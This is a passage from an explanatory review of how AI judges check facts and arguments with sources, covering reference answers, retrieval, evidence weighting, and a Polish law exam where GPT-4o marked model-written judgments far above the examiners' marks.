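| Neither | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| The source | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| A reference answer | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Both | 0.618 | About 0.90 |

The reference was more useful than the source on questions with one right answer. For news summaries, the reference was useless on its own, and adding it to the source article removed most of the article's benefit. The judge wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences when given only the article, and 70% when also given the reference summary. Two good summaries of an article can mention different facts, so a judge that compares them will call accurate sentences unsupported when the reference doesn't mention the same facts.

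The team tested only one judge on one set of summaries, but the explanation should apply to research reports too. One good report on phone bans could discuss attendance while another discusses bullying. A judge that used the first as its reference might mark down the second for accurate sentences about bullying.

The judge doesn't need the whole source. Given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it had a recall of 0.908, compared with 0.927 for the full source, and slightly more false alarms. Mixing the source with up to ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by 2 to 5 percentage points. Replacing it with the source for a different answer was far worse, producing 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 when the judge had no source.

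A much smaller program did as well as the language model when it had the right source. It used an entailment model to link each claim to the source sentences that support or contradict it. It found 92.7% of the marked errors, compared with 91.5% for the language model, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. But on news summaries, which paraphrase the article, its balanced accuracy was only 0.522. A small program may be enough to check figures and close restatements, but checking a report that paraphrases its sources will probably require a larger model.

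### When the judge trusts its training instead

A judge may not follow the evidence it is given. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked 13 judges to mark answers by comparing them with a reference. They then swapped some of the references for wrong ones and wrote answers to match. Under the instructions, the judges should have marked these answers correct, but many rejected them.

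This table shows how much four judges' accuracy fell when the team replaced the reference answer with a random answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Each range covers four sets of questions.

| Judge | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27 to 49 points |
| Qwen-3-30B | 13 to 49 points |
| Qwen-3-30B, "thinking" version | 2 to 14 points |
| GPT-5 | 0.4 to 2.8 points |

The judges' own beliefs seem to cause the drop in accuracy. Accuracy hardly fell when the substitute reference was the answer the judge would have given. It also fell less for facts that change quickly than for facts that never change. A judge may therefore accept a page about last week's election but reject one reporting a new finding that contradicts something long established.

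Lee and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of automated judges, but the results for GPT-5 suggest otherwise, at least for short answers. The "thinking" version of Qwen also did much better than the ordinary one. Changing the prompt was less effective. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step reduced the fall from 27 points to 16 on PopQA but increased it from 49 to 66 on science questions.

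Some models in Zahraei's study also relied on their training over a supplied document. If a source looks wrong, a checker could instead report both that the source supports the claim and that it may contain an error.

### Believing a page because it is on topic

A judge can also make the opposite mistake and accept a page's claim because the page matches the question. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models contested questions along with web pages that disagreed about the answers. The models relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question and largely ignored features that people look for, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. Those models are old, so the result is more useful as a warning about what to test in current judges than as a description of them.

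A relevant page can also be out of date. One question in Badshah's study is which North African country's flag is just green, and the reference answer is Libya. The top search result describes the plain green flag of the Libyan Arab Jamahiriya, but that state fell in 2011 and Libya's flag now has red, black and green stripes. The answer under test was Chad, so the judge was right to reject it. If the answer had been Libya, a judge that followed the search result would probably have accepted it, and the study would have counted that verdict as correct.

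The other two results for this question came from Facebook and Reddit, and neither excerpt answered it. The judge's instructions were to choose "True" if the search results supported the answer and "False" if they contradicted it, with no mention of a page's age or reliability. This omission may not matter much for trivia, where most pages agree, but it would for a disputed question.

Suppose a judge is checking whether phone bans raise scores. It finds two blog posts that say they do and one large trial that found no effect. A judge that counted pages would conclude that bans work. But suppose, with invented numbers, that each post is 1.2 times as likely to appear if bans work as if they don't, while the trial's result is five times as likely if they don't work as if they do. Starting from even odds, the three pages together give odds of 1.2 × 1.2 / 5 = 0.29 to 1, or a 22% chance that bans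 work.

The judge would have to estimate those weights itself, and a title and a short excerpt give it little information for doing so. The lawyer in Vink's study wanted to know which court had made a ruling and when, and a search excerpt may well omit those details.

### A law exam with retrieval

An experiment with a Polish law exam shows that better access to facts doesn't necessarily produce better arguments or better marking. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska et al., 2025) tested three models on the 2025 exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. Candidates take a multiple-choice test and then write a judgment on a sample case. The models used a system that searched legislation, legal commentary and earlier rulings. The official examiners marked the models' work, and GPT-4o also marked the written judgments.

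| Model | Past tests, without and with retrieval | 2025 test, without and with retrieval | Written judgment, examiners' mark | Written judgment, GPT-4o's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77.9%, 88.4% | 72%, 74% | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.5%, 85.1% | 64%, 67% | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 65.9%, 77.4% | 64%, 70% | 8 | 85 |

(Claude ran out of time after 30 of the 50 questions in 2025, so the 67% covers only those.)

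Retrieval raised every model's score on past tests by at least 10 points, but by much less on the new one. The team had chosen the search system that did best on the past tests, so those gains probably overstate its benefit. In 2025, GPT-4.1 scored 84% and Bielik 78% with a simpler search that also used the answer options, but Claude's score fell to 54%. Each question was worth 2 points, so small differences mean little.

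None of the three models reached the 50 marks needed to pass the written part, even though they, unlike the human candidates, could search earlier rulings. The examiners gave all three zero for their use of legal provisions. GPT-4.1's judgment looked authentic to the examiners at first glance, but it cited irrelevant rulings and addressed a problem that wasn't in the case.

GPT-4o gave each of these judgments 28 out of 30 marks for legal provisions, even though it had the official marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. It also put the three judgments within 5 marks of one another, while the examiners' marks spanned 29 marks. GPT-4o already had the evidence that the arguments were wrong, so better retrieval would not have helped.

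This was one judge marking three texts about a single case, and GPT-4o is now old. Karp and colleagues also describe the examiners' comments inconsistently. They say that, for the same case, Claude should have named a panel of three adjudicators and GPT-4.1 should have named only one. But mistakes of that size can't explain a gap of 51 to 77 marks between the judge and the examiners.

### What a search can't supply

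Suppose a judge checks sentence 4 of the phone passage and finds a good trial in which scores rose three points more in schools assigned to ban phones than in the others. The conclusion has some support, but the writer's argument is no better, because the passage doesn't mention the trial. A judge that reported only "supported" would hide this. It could instead give two verdicts, that the claim is probably true and that the passage doesn't show it.

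A search also can't identify a missing warrant. The judge must identify that the argument depends on scores from similar schools that kept phones before it can look for them. A query that repeats the words of sentence 4 may return dozens of pages about phones and exams without any comparison to such schools. Once the judge has stated the warrant, retrieval can help test it.

Searching the web also does not guarantee that the judge's assessment is independent of the writer's sources. In Badshah's tests, the models had answered from memory, so the judge's search results were new evidence. The writer of a deep research report has already searched the web, and a judge that uses the same search engine and similar queries will probably read many of the same pages.

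Suppose a report makes 1,000 claims, each taken accurately from a different page, and 10% of those pages are wrong. A judge that reads the same pages will approve all 1,000 claims, including the 100 false ones. If it instead reads an independent page for each claim, and 10% of those pages are also wrong, it will catch about 90 of the false claims. It will also reject about 90 of the 900 true ones, so a person would still have to check the rejected claims.

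Five news sites may all repeat one press release, so pages with different web addresses aren't necessarily independent. A developer could reduce the overlap by having the judge trace each page to its original source. The judge could also run its first searches from the research question, before it reads the report, which would give it a better chance of finding studies the writer left out.
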